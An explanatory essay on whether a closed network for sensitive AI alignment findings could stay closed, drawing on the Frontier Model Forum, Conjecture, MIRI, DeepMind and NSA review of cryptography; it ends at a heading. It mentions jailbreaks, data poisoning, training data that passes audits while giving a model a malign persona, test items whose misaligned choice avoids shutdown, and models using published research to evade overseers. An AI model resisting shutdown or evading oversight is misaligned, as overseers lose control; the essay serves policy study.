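# Can a Closed Network for Sensitive AI Alignment Findings Stay Closed?

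## What would a closed network for alignment findings hold, and how could it fail?

AI alignment is research on whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, distinguishes it from AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI through technical controls, organisational procedures and governance standards. Navaie treats alignment as the narrower technical problem of keeping a highly capable system's objectives and behaviour compatible with human values, even under attack or in conditions its training did not cover. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, test whether they deceive their overseers, and study their internal computations, which is called mechanistic interpretability. According to *The 2026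 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some leading developers now use interpretability to supplement their alignment tests, though how much practical value it adds is still unclear.

An alignment finding is a research result about whether, why or how an AI system pursues its developers' aims. Some are dual-use findings, which help protective work but also help people misuse AI or build riskier AI. Alignment methods are dual-use too. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, point out that an alignment technique does not itself determine whose values it serves. The training that stops a chatbot from giving out bomb-making instructions can also stop it from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political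 ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

One proposed response is a closed network, a set of vetted people and organisations who share findings with one another but not with the public. Most versions include tiered access, which limits more sensitive material to fewer, more closely vetted readers. How hard such a network would be to run depends a good deal on what its members share.

### What the network would hold

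The network would most obviously hold findings about weaknesses in safeguards. Developers usually make a trained model safe by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of good behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that safety acquired this way can be fragile. A result showing how easily a model stops refusing harmful requests can help its developer fix the weakness, but it can also help an attacker exploit it. The review also describes how some researchers responded to the fragility by filtering dangerous material out of the text that a model first learns from. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biological threats, and their models withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of threat-related text. So at least one good defence was a response to a weakness that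 researchers had discussed openly.

Researchers also train models to behave badly on purpose, to learn how the behaviour arises and whether tests detect it. The training methods are sensitive because somebody could apply them to a model meant for release, and some would be hard to detect. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Qureshi (2026) and the researcher Owain Evans discussed training data that would have passed a very thorough safety audit but still gave a model a malign persona.

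Other findings are sensitive because they make models more capable. Someone studying why a model behaves oddly in unfamiliar situations may find a way to make it learn faster, which a company with no interest in safety could use just as well. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, the rulebook of a London AI company, treats it as certain that some of its alignment staff will come across such findings. Staff mark every project as secret, private or public, and share secret projects only with selected individuals and private ones only with selected groups. The usual historical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers helped develop it, and it also helped turn raw text predictors into useful products. They still disagree about how much it sped up the industry.

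Test sets are different because they don't help anyone do harm. They lose their value when a model trains on them, since a good score may then reflect memory. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,174 test questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. The misaligned action is always tempting, for instance because it lets the system avoid a shutdown. A model that had seen the answers could score perfectly without being any safer.

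Tice and colleagues used the questions to study the last kind of candidate, descriptions of AI failures from which future models might learn to fail. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and varied only the text about AI. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered that rate to 31%, while instead adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI, which made up about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%.

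That is real evidence that models pick up behaviour from what people write about them, but it supports secrecy less than it might seem to. The rise to 51% did not carry over to a second set of questions, for which the team had written no matching documents. After the usual later safety training, the model trained on bad examples did better than the ordinary one. The filter flagged about 9% of all the training text, including science fiction, and withheld research papers would be a tiny part of that. Adding documents about AI systems that behave well worked best. It brought the rate down to 9% and requires no secrecy. Tice and colleagues published their models, data and tests.

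A related worry is that a capable model could use published research to evade its overseers. *Is Open Alignment Research Creating an Infohazard?*, a short forum post, calls the public literature an "adversarial manual" for misaligned systems. The post assumes this and reports no experiment.

Test sets and failure descriptions mainly need to be kept out of training data, and only secondarily away from people. A member can talk about a test set over lunch without harming it, but a copy left on a public web page may ruin it. Researchers already put canary strings into some documents. These are unique sequences of characters that let developers find the documents and remove them from training data. The method can fail because people quote and discuss a paper in places where nobody adds the string, and because each developer has to choose to filter. Still, a login page and a canary string might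 give these materials much of the protection a closed network would, so the case for a network rests mainly on the other three kinds of material.

### Reasons to withhold and reasons to publish

The general argument for restriction goes back to *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from the spread of true information. Three of the forms it describes matter here. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may let a competent developer work out the details. Sometimes it is enough merely to show that something is possible. An attention hazard arises when someone points to material that is already public, which saves an adversary from having to search for it.

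Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues add in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a laboratory can publish a withheld finding later but cannot take back one it has published. They also worry about who benefits from publication, because even if nine in ten groups building advanced AI are careful, the careless tenth reads the same papers and may be the most likely to deploy something dangerous.

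Some writers would restrict almost everything. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Leake (2024) argued that far more people, with far more money, are trying to build superintelligent AI than to align it, and that it is hard to tell in advance which group an idea will help. Leake therefore wanted such ideas shared only among trusted alignment researchers, but conceded that no infrastructure for this existed and advised readers to keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime.

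Most of the researchers who replied thought this went much too far. One reply supposed that more than ten people work on capability for every one who works on safety, and that the two groups are equally able. If the whole safety field switched to capability work, it would then speed that work up by less than 10%. Ending publication, by contrast, might slow safety research by 50%, though that figure is an illustration that nobody measured. The argument would also fail if safety researchers produced unusually powerful capability insights, which is why the dispute over human feedback matters. But it rightly puts the burden on those who want to close the field to show that its accidental contributions to capability are large.

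Other replies held that untested ideas are worth little. AI researchers see a great many of them and mostly ignore those without experimental support, so the value lies in knowing which ideas work. This argument is persuasive, and it counts against a closed network as well as against Leake.

If the valuable part of a finding is the news that something works, a member can pass it on in a sentence without copying any files. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard, and such ideas are much harder to contain than data.

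Openness also lets outside readers find mistakes and repeat experiments, though alignment research gets less of this checking than one might expect. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny, only one person coded it, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks runs up to 27.8%. Secrecy may therefore remove few existing checks, but a closed network has to organise every check itself, whereas anyone who later takes an interest can check published work.

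A closed network would not help against some kinds of misuse. Ball and Hackemann worry most about governments and the companies that train large models, which are also the most likely members of any vetted network. If a member used the findings for censorship, secrecy would protect that member rather than the people it censored. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, but they ask for better auditing and more competition between models, among other things. Bostrom also warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests, that clumsy attempts to hide information draw attention to its value, and that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing.

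### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

General arguments do not settle particular cases. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to assess them in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, perhaps by discovering it themselves, and whether attackers have the skill to apply it. They also consider how much effort defenders can put into finding a remedy, whether an adequate one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone at risk. Publication is dangerous when it gives attackers new knowledge they can use and defenders have no effective response.

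Under this framework, disclosing a software bug often favours defence, because the manufacturer can write a patch and users can install it. AI researchers borrowed much of their thinking about disclosure from this experience, which Shevlane and Dafoe think was a mistake. When someone uses AI for fraud or propaganda, the weak point may be human judgement or a social institution, which no one can fix quickly. They tentatively conclude that AI researchers cannot assume publication favours defence, and that the balance will differ from one area to another. The framework includes no weights for its factors.

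It also predates the mass use of chatbots, and some AI weaknesses look more like software bugs now than they did then. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter in front of it, and Ball and Hackemann rate such controls as easy to change but superficial. Once a company has released a model's weights (its learned numbers), anyone with suitable computers can run the model, and no later fix is sure to reach the copies. The same weakness might therefore justify a short silence for a hosted model, but silence could only postpone the problem for a released one. Capability insights can't be patched, whether the model is hosted or released.

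### A proposal and its reception

*Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a September 2022 forum post by a writer using the name porby, describes what such a network might look like. It starts with three imaginary researchers. The first works alone and stumbles on a technique that improves a model's behaviour and makes training dramatically faster, but has no trusted contacts to tell. The second wants to know whether anyone has already explored a topic, but fears that asking in public would draw attention to obscure work that could be used in capability research. The third works for a large company that has found something relevant to alignment. The company won't pursue the result because it doesn't improve capability, and won't release it because it might reveal future products.

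In this last case the obstacle is commercial, and the information may not be dangerous. A network that served all three researchers would hold trade secrets alongside hazardous findings, and its members would have different reasons for protecting each.

Under the proposal, anyone could submit material, from a question to a full paper with data and code, but readers would need explicit approval. Each item could carry its own minimum access requirement, and only a handful of people would see the most sensitive items. Contracts would back up the technical protection, since companies would want a legal guarantee before showing anything to outsiders. Permissions could not simply be ranked from less to more trusted, because a company might accept a junior academic as a reader and refuse a senior employee of a competitor. An employer might also keep its staff out of the network because it would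 regard them as legally tainted once they had read other firms' secrets.

People who can submit but not read cannot find out for themselves whether their work duplicates someone else's. Somebody with wide access has to read the submissions, notice connections, and give advice without revealing what others have submitted. This job is the hardest part of the design, and whoever does it needs to know the field well and be trusted by nearly everyone in it.

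porby then put the idea to about a dozen people in the field. The general view was that it might be useful if it took off, but it did not solve a problem that any of them was having. For the coordinating work there were "zero enthusiastic takers". porby also came to expect that staff of large organisations would submit nothing they would not have published openly, and concluded that the gap in coordination was real but that this system would not fill it well. In the discussion below the post, another writer argued that asking individuals about their own problems misses the point, since the problem is a collective one, and proposed a single shared workspace without item-by-item permissions. That would remove most of the coordinating work, at the price of showing every member everything.

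A dozen informal conversations in 2022 are weak evidence about demand today. The large AI developers have since agreed to share some safety information among themselves, and participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing broad insights widely and details only with trusted technical bodies. The staffing problem depends less on the date, because the people best able to run such a network are also those whose research time is most valuable. porby doubted that paying them to coordinate instead would be a good use of their time.

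### Three ways out and two tests

A finding can escape from a closed network through a leak, theft or independent rediscovery. A leak occurs when someone with permission to see the material discloses it, deliberately or carelessly. Theft occurs when someone without that permission takes it. Independent rediscovery occurs when outsiders reach the same result without help from the network.

Outside attackers and insiders require different defences. *giving the alignment research community an edge*, a forum note about a restricted site for alignment researchers, predicted that foreign governments would try to hack it and that moles would infiltrate the community to gain access. Encryption and good computer security protect against hackers, but a mole has a valid login, so the network has to rely on vetting, limits on what each member sees, and records of who read what. porby thought secrets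 were most likely to leak through hiring, since anyone who wanted them could offer a senior researcher a lot of money to change jobs. A contract can stop that person from handing over documents far more easily than it can stop them from using their knowledge of which experiments are worth running.

None of these defences affects independent rediscovery. If rival laboratories are working on the same questions with similar models, secrecy only keeps a finding from them until they reach it themselves. A secretive group may also be limited in how far ahead it can stay. Writing about weapons, Bostrom suggested that information may leak faster as the gap between leader and follower grows, so a country might be able to keep secret only about one generation of technology beyond its rival's level. His conjecture was about states, but outsiders would have a similar reason to pry into a network that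 was well ahead of published research.

Two tests apply to any such arrangement. The first is containment, meaning how well and for how long a finding stays inside. The time needed depends on the finding. A weakness in a hosted model needs protection until the company has fixed it, and a test set needs protection until researchers have replaced it. The need to protect a capability insight has no natural end date, which makes it the most demanding kind of finding for the network to hold.

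The other test is scientific output, meaning the amount and reliability of members' alignment research compared with what they would have produced in the open. The two tests conflict over the most basic design choice, the number of members. Each additional member could leak findings, but could also catch errors in a field where Navaie's pilot found no independent checking.

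## What do AI developers already share or withhold in private?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, runs the closest thing to a closed network for alignment findings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it in 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. In March 2025 its member companies signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about certain dangers, and announced it in the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. By May 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

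### The Forum's agreement

Members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in the data a model learns from). Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission, so members can exchange details of suspected attackers and their methods. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking, acting autonomously, or helping someone build a biological weapon.

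Before the agreement, the Forum briefed members on lessons from work that other members were publishing, including OpenAI's threat reports and several jailbreaks from Anthropic. It also worked for about a year with members' experts and lawyers to settle what members could share and what legal protection they needed.

The lawyers mattered because antitrust law limits how far competitors may coordinate, and rivals sharing technical information can look like collusion. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, stated that the Forum's legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure antitrust compliance, but gave no details. The wider legal position still looks unsettled. Seventeen months after the Forum's members had signed, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel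 and Crane, 2026) argued for a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing models and doing safety research. Such a rule is easy to apply to a list of jailbreaks but would be much harder to apply to an insight about training, because an engineer who has learned it for safety purposes can't set it aside when working on the next product.

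The brief also separates information sharing from incident reporting, two activities that people often confuse. Companies share information continually and by choice, in several directions, so that all of them can learn. They report an incident to an authority after a specific event, usually because a law or order requires it. The Forum warns that if joining a sharing scheme exposes companies to reporting duties, they will share less. It therefore recommends voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings.

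Many alignment findings resemble near misses. If a model deceives its testers in an experiment, nobody has been hurt and there may be no incident to report, so a voluntary channel may be the only way for other developers to learn of it privately. But voluntary sharing also suits the companies, since what they tell one another need not reach a regulator. The Forum's advice on where reporting should stop deserves some caution because its members are the firms that would have to file the reports.

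### What outsiders can check

According to the February update, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, among other things. The Frontier Model Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests in biology or computer security that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. By May it was reporting "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

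The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its page on the members' information-sharing agreement, lists only three public documents from the first 14 months. The Forum gave no figures and described no particular improvement. An outsider can learn who belongs to the agreement and what it is meant to cover, but not how many items members have shared, whether some members receive information without sharing any, or whether anything has leaked. The agreement therefore shows that competitors will join a closed network, but it is almost no evidence of how well such a network keeps its secrets. Specific examples might be hazardous to publish, but a yearly count of items in each category would help an attacker very little.

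The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to build further channels that include governments. It also wants to distribute tools and resources that are "too sensitive to release publicly" because of their information hazards. That plan comes closest to the network porby proposed in 2022. porby expected staff of large organisations to submit only what they would have published anyway. The exchange of jailbreak collections suggests this was too pessimistic, at least for attacks that threaten every member.

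### How much of this is alignment research

Alignment findings are not one of the three categories, though some would fit within them. A result showing how easily someone can remove a model's refusals describes a vulnerability. Evidence that a model can operate without its overseers might fall under capabilities of concern, since the Forum names model autonomy as an example. An explanation of why a certain kind of training makes models deceptive is harder to classify, because it may not involve a flaw in an existing product, an attacker, or a dangerous capability.

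The May brief mentions safety research only as a permitted use of the information members receive. An alignment team can study another company's jailbreaks under this rule, but the brief contains no request for the team to share its own results in return. Insights that would make models more capable also seem to fall outside the agreement. The 2025 announcement mentions "capability advances", but its examples are dangerous abilities, not methods for training better models.

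Judging by the published categories and examples, this is mainly an exchange of attack reports. The Frontier Model Forum defends the narrow scope by saying it connects teams working on the same problems and gives them information they can act on. That is probably right, and for the same reason success here would not transfer easily to alignment research. Every member gains by blocking a jailbreak, but a member that shares a training insight may lose an advantage over the other five.

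### Model copying and a planned standards body

The Forum's work has since involved commercial interests more openly, in a dispute over distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic called for coordinated action by companies and governments.

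In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying. The Forum's May brief does not mention distillation, although its category of threats is broad enough to include it. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory on the copying of American models. It named six Chinese companies and described how they spread requests across many accounts and providers to avoid detection. The agencies marked it for unrestricted circulation, so they evidently thought the benefit of warning possible targets outweighed the risk of showing the copiers how much the agencies knew.

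Anthropic presents copying as a safety problem because the copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It also says copying lets a competitor gain powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. Both claims are plausible. Sharing account records serves both safety and commercial purposes, so an outsider who knew only that Forum members were sharing them could not tell which purpose had motivated them.

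The same three companies are also planning a standards body. OpenAI confirmed this on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. According to Stan's summary of the reports, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the companies modelled the body on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

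The plan is closer to what the Forum calls incident reporting than to what it calls information sharing, except that the firms themselves would set up the body that writes the rules. Auditors might eventually confirm some of what outsiders now have to take on trust. Nobody has yet set out the body's enforcement powers, and the reported plan includes no channel for research findings.

### Conjecture's rules for its own staff

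Secrets ought to be easier to keep inside one organisation, which can choose and dismiss its staff. Even so, Conjecture explained in 2022 why it did not trust every employee with every secret. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74% (0.99^30). It falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. For 100 people at 99% each, it is 37%, and a network that joined several companies could easily have 100 readers. The percentages are only illustrations, and the calculation assumes that each person's discretion is independent of everyone else's, but it shows why Conjecture divides its secrets among small groups.

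Conjecture keeps a written list of who knows about each secret project. People on the list can object to adding someone, and a coordinator with access to every project makes the final decision. Private projects, the middle of Conjecture's three levels, are shared with groups that can be loosely defined and may include other organisations. Conjecture advises staff to use this level sparingly because it is less clear than the other two. When Conjecture works with another organisation on a restricted project, each side's coordinator gets access, so the rules could in principle link several organisations.

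Staff can make a project secret more easily than they can open it. Anyone may ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. All the members of a secret project and the coordinator must agree to make it private. All the members of a private project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree to make it public.

The rules cover more than results. Staff may not reveal that Conjecture is using a published technique to train models faster, or even that it is interested in doing so, because that would draw attention to the technique. By default, they discuss restricted projects aloud and keep them out of written messages and documents. This probably reduces leaks, but it also leaves colleagues with less written material to check. It is also in tension with Conjecture's own view that most ideas are "brain food", valuable only when people share them.

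Conjecture expected the rules to be hard on its staff. Most of them got much of their social life from co-workers, and someone who couldn't discuss their work might become isolated. The company thought stressed or isolated employees were more likely to break secrecy, and considered giving everyone at least one project that wasn't secret. It designed the policy to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies to later rules. The document records what Conjecture intended in July 2022, before it had much experience with the policy.

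### What came of MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, announced in its *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected publication to bring a specific safety benefit.

One reason was that MIRI could not predict what its work would lead to. It was trying to clarify basic concepts, such as what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a chosen goal. It hoped for something like interval arithmetic, which uses upper and lower bounds to track errors in calculations but does not make computers faster. Such a result would be safe to publish. The work might instead turn out more like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to discovering the methods that can.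 MIRI thought it might take a long time to learn which kind of result it had, and wanted to be able to delay publication until it knew.

MIRI also argued that secrecy would help its researchers think. Many of them had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences for AI capability they had not yet worked out. They reported thinking more freely and having wider discussions at retreats where everyone understood that nothing would be shared. The new policy would let them have an idea first and judge its danger later. If this effect is real, a closed network could produce more than open research does, at least in its early stages. The evidence is reports from people who already favoured the arrangement, and MIRI published no measure of their output.

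MIRI also had practical reasons for withholding its research. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and MIRI believed that few outsiders were getting much from its explanations. It expected withholding research to make recruitment and fundraising harder and to reduce the useful criticism it received from researchers elsewhere. It called these drawbacks substantial, but still predicted that its work would go significantly faster overall.

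Two years later, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the undisclosed project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. They gave up partly because they were moving too slowly. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

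So any gain in speed, as predicted, was not large enough. That does not show that secrecy caused the failure, and Soares did not blame it. The project had begun in 2017, before the policy, and most ambitious research fails whether or not anyone publishes it. There was also no comparable open project. Secrecy did make the failure less useful to others. Soares described the aim, which was to find foundations for AI that did not rely on the usual methods of machine learning, but a researcher with a similar idea could not study the attempts to see where they failed. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it would probably prioritize policy and public communication over research, because it doubted that alignment work would succeed in time and had found the public more receptive than it expected.

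MIRI's silence about its work has also made it hard for donors to assess the organization. In a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, a reader assumed that MIRI had withheld most of its work as hazardous and asked for at least the costs and hours involved. A MIRI employee replied that people overestimate how much MIRI withheld for that reason. He wrote that it publishes no complete list of projects and budgets mainly because it wants to try unusual things without justifying each one.

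### DeepMind's embargo and the problem of motive

Google DeepMind restricts publication for commercial reasons, according to its researchers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists there, that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI (quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One said they could not imagine the company now releasing its 2017 work on transformers, the design behind today's language models, which OpenAI and other rivals built on. A former researcher told the newspaper that the company had come to care more about products than about publishing for the public good (Xataka On, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*).

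Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could use, or papers in which its Gemini model compared badly with others. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, citing the same report, adds that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. These accounts come from unnamed current and former staff and may understate other reasons for delay.

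The papers on OpenAI's weaknesses are the hardest to interpret. A laboratory might hold such a paper back until OpenAI had fixed the problem, or to avoid a quarrel with a rival that could publish similar findings about Gemini. In both cases the public sees no paper, and a six-month delay would suit either purpose.

Whether a company has told its competitors about a vulnerability can sometimes indicate why it is keeping it from the public. A company concerned about safety has good reason to warn other developers whose models share the vulnerability, while a company protecting its market position will want to keep its advantage from competitors most of all. The Forum's members exchange jailbreaks with each other, which suggests a safety motive, although only members can see the exchange happening. This test does not work for capability insights, because a company worried about reckless AI development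 and one worried about market share would both hide these from rivals.

Conjecture's written secrecy policy covers information that would speed up the development of more capable AI. It expressly excludes public relations and reputational risks, so an employee could not properly use it to bury an embarrassing result. But the coordinator who applies the policy also runs the company, and outsiders would have to take his word for why a project was secret.

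## Did NSA review of academic cryptography keep anything secret?

Outsiders find it hard to judge secrecy at Conjecture or DeepMind because insiders make the decisions. In the 1980s, American researchers in cryptography, the study of codes, showed their papers before publication to an outside reviewer, the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own. The review was voluntary, and at least one researcher withheld work because of it. But the best-documented attempts to suppress academic results in those years all failed, usually because the results had already spread.

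Until the 1970s, governments did almost all cryptography research. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a shared key. British government cryptographers had discovered it earlier but kept it secret. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT produced a practical version called RSA. In a magazine history of the dispute over academic cryptography, Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that the MIT group offered their technical paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope and got 7,000 requests. NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material but still regarded their technique as classified.

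*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes several of NSA's fears about published research. Foreign governments might use it to adopt codes that NSA could not break, find weaknesses in the codes they already had, or attack American codes. Coding machines stay in service for a long time, and some that the government used in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War. NSA therefore hoped to protect some knowledge for decades, far longer than a company needs to fix a weakness in a chatbot.

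### A letter, two patents and two grants

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that publishing or presenting research on codes might break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists soon found that he worked for NSA. He had been promoting this use of export law inside the agency and then wrote the letter on his own initiative, according to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), an internal NSA history that was later declassified by the agency. A Senate committee also concluded that he had acted alone.

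Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. The lawyer thought publication was legal but recommended that students not present their own work, because the university would find it harder to justify paying their legal costs. So Hellman presented the papers of his students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig at the symposium while they stood on stage with him. The government took no action. Hellman had tried to avoid a clash by asking NSA which topics he should stay away from, but its staff would not tell him. A closed network would have the same difficulty with outside researchers, because telling them which topics to avoid would also show them which topics are worth investigating.

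Patent law gave the government more power to enforce secrecy. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows defence agencies the applications that might concern them. If the head of an agency thinks disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order, and anyone who then reveals the invention risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate, and agency heads had delegated the decision to subordinates. Most orders covered inventions by the government or its contractors that already carried secrecy markings. In 1979, only 43 orders covered applications without such markings.

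George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received such an order in April 1978. A foundation linked to the university had applied for a patent on his encryption device the previous October. Davida first heard about the order by telephone, with several students in the room. He later told Congress that a university was no place to keep secrets. The department's secretary might have sent his technical report to anybody who asked, and he had described some of the work in a grant proposal. He now had to name the people he had sent the report to, and he worried that he might have to prove he had not leaked it.

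Newspapers across the country covered the story, and the Patent Office withdrew the order in June. Admiral Bobby Inman, NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print and a middle manager had made the decision. He set up a higher-level committee to check future requests.

At about the same time as Davida's order, NSA obtained another on a cheap voice scrambler designed by engineers in Seattle. NSA's reviewers disagreed about whether the device was a threat, and Inman personally chose secrecy. The Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978, after one of the inventors accused NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. Inman later said that the affair had helped market the scrambler, because its publicists could argue that anything NSA wanted to restrict must be worth buying. By obtaining the order, NSA had created what Bostrom calls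 an attention hazard.

Secrecy orders applied only to people who sought a patent, so Davida could have published the same device in a journal without risking an order. Inman made this point himself, apparently to show that NSA had not interfered with academic freedom. It also shows that the law could do little to contain academic results.

Reviewing grant proposals gave NSA a way to act earlier. In 1977, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, agreed to send cryptography proposals to NSA for comment. NSF said it would not accept advice against a grant unless NSA gave reasons. NSA had already looked at some proposals, including one from Rivest, who later used the grant to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, Rivest's wording was too general for the agency to spot the threat. He may not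 have been able to be more specific, since researchers applying for grants often don't know what they will find.

In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He said that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men talk to NSA about funding. On 14 August an NSF official telephoned Adleman to say that the foundation would not pay for parts of his project. Inman called the next day and offered NSA funding. Adleman did not want it because he feared that NSA might try to classify his work and cut off his funds if he refused.

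NSF approved Adleman's grant in December, but on the condition that he report any result that might need classification and delay publishing it for up to sixty days while the government decided. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest as unnecessary, because it already sent its cryptography papers to NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment. After negotiation over the wording, Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

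### The voluntary procedure

A panel of senior NSA staff gave Inman three options: do nothing, seek legislation, or ask companies and academics to cooperate voluntarily. One part of the agency favoured doing nothing, because a public argument might prompt other countries to buy better codes. Inman first chose legislation, and NSA's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive material for up to five years, with up to five years in prison for anyone who disobeyed. Johnson describes the draft as "dead on arrival", because both Congress and the White House wanted fewer Pentagon controls on trade.

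Inman then appealed to researchers directly. In October 1978 he gave the first press interview by an NSA director and called for a dialogue with universities. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* recounts that he also warned that NSA might seek legislation if the two sides could not agree. Few researchers would have known that NSA's own bill had fared poorly.

The American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, responded by forming the Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists chosen by their professional societies, university administrators, and NSA's general counsel. Davida was also a member. The group did not seek security clearances, so NSA could not show it the evidence that secrecy was necessary. The group accepted the need for secrecy as a working hypothesis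 but rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not assess that need and partly because it thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

Under the procedure the group recommended in 1981, NSA would consult the professional societies and decide which subjects to cover. It would then invite authors working on those subjects to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. NSA would return each manuscript promptly. If it wanted changes, deletions or a delay, it would explain why "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five people, two appointed by NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals could decline to take part, and they did not have to follow any recommendation from NSA or the panel.

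NSA's appointees could not control the appeal panel, which was a real concession. The explanations were a weaker protection. Telling an author that a paper exposed a flaw in a foreign code would also reveal that NSA could probably read that code, so NSA might have been least able to give its reasons in the cases that mattered most.

Davida, the only member to dissent, opposed any restraint. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He had told Congress that microprocessors could turn an abstract procedure into an encryption machine almost overnight. He also thought that electronic spying was a greater danger to banks and other businesses than published research was to NSA, and that NSA would remain effective only if the field kept advancing. He feared that voluntary review would be a step towards compulsory review.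 His other arguments have held up better than this fear, which seems to have been mistaken, since the scheme was still voluntary in 1989.

### What NSA saw and what it stopped

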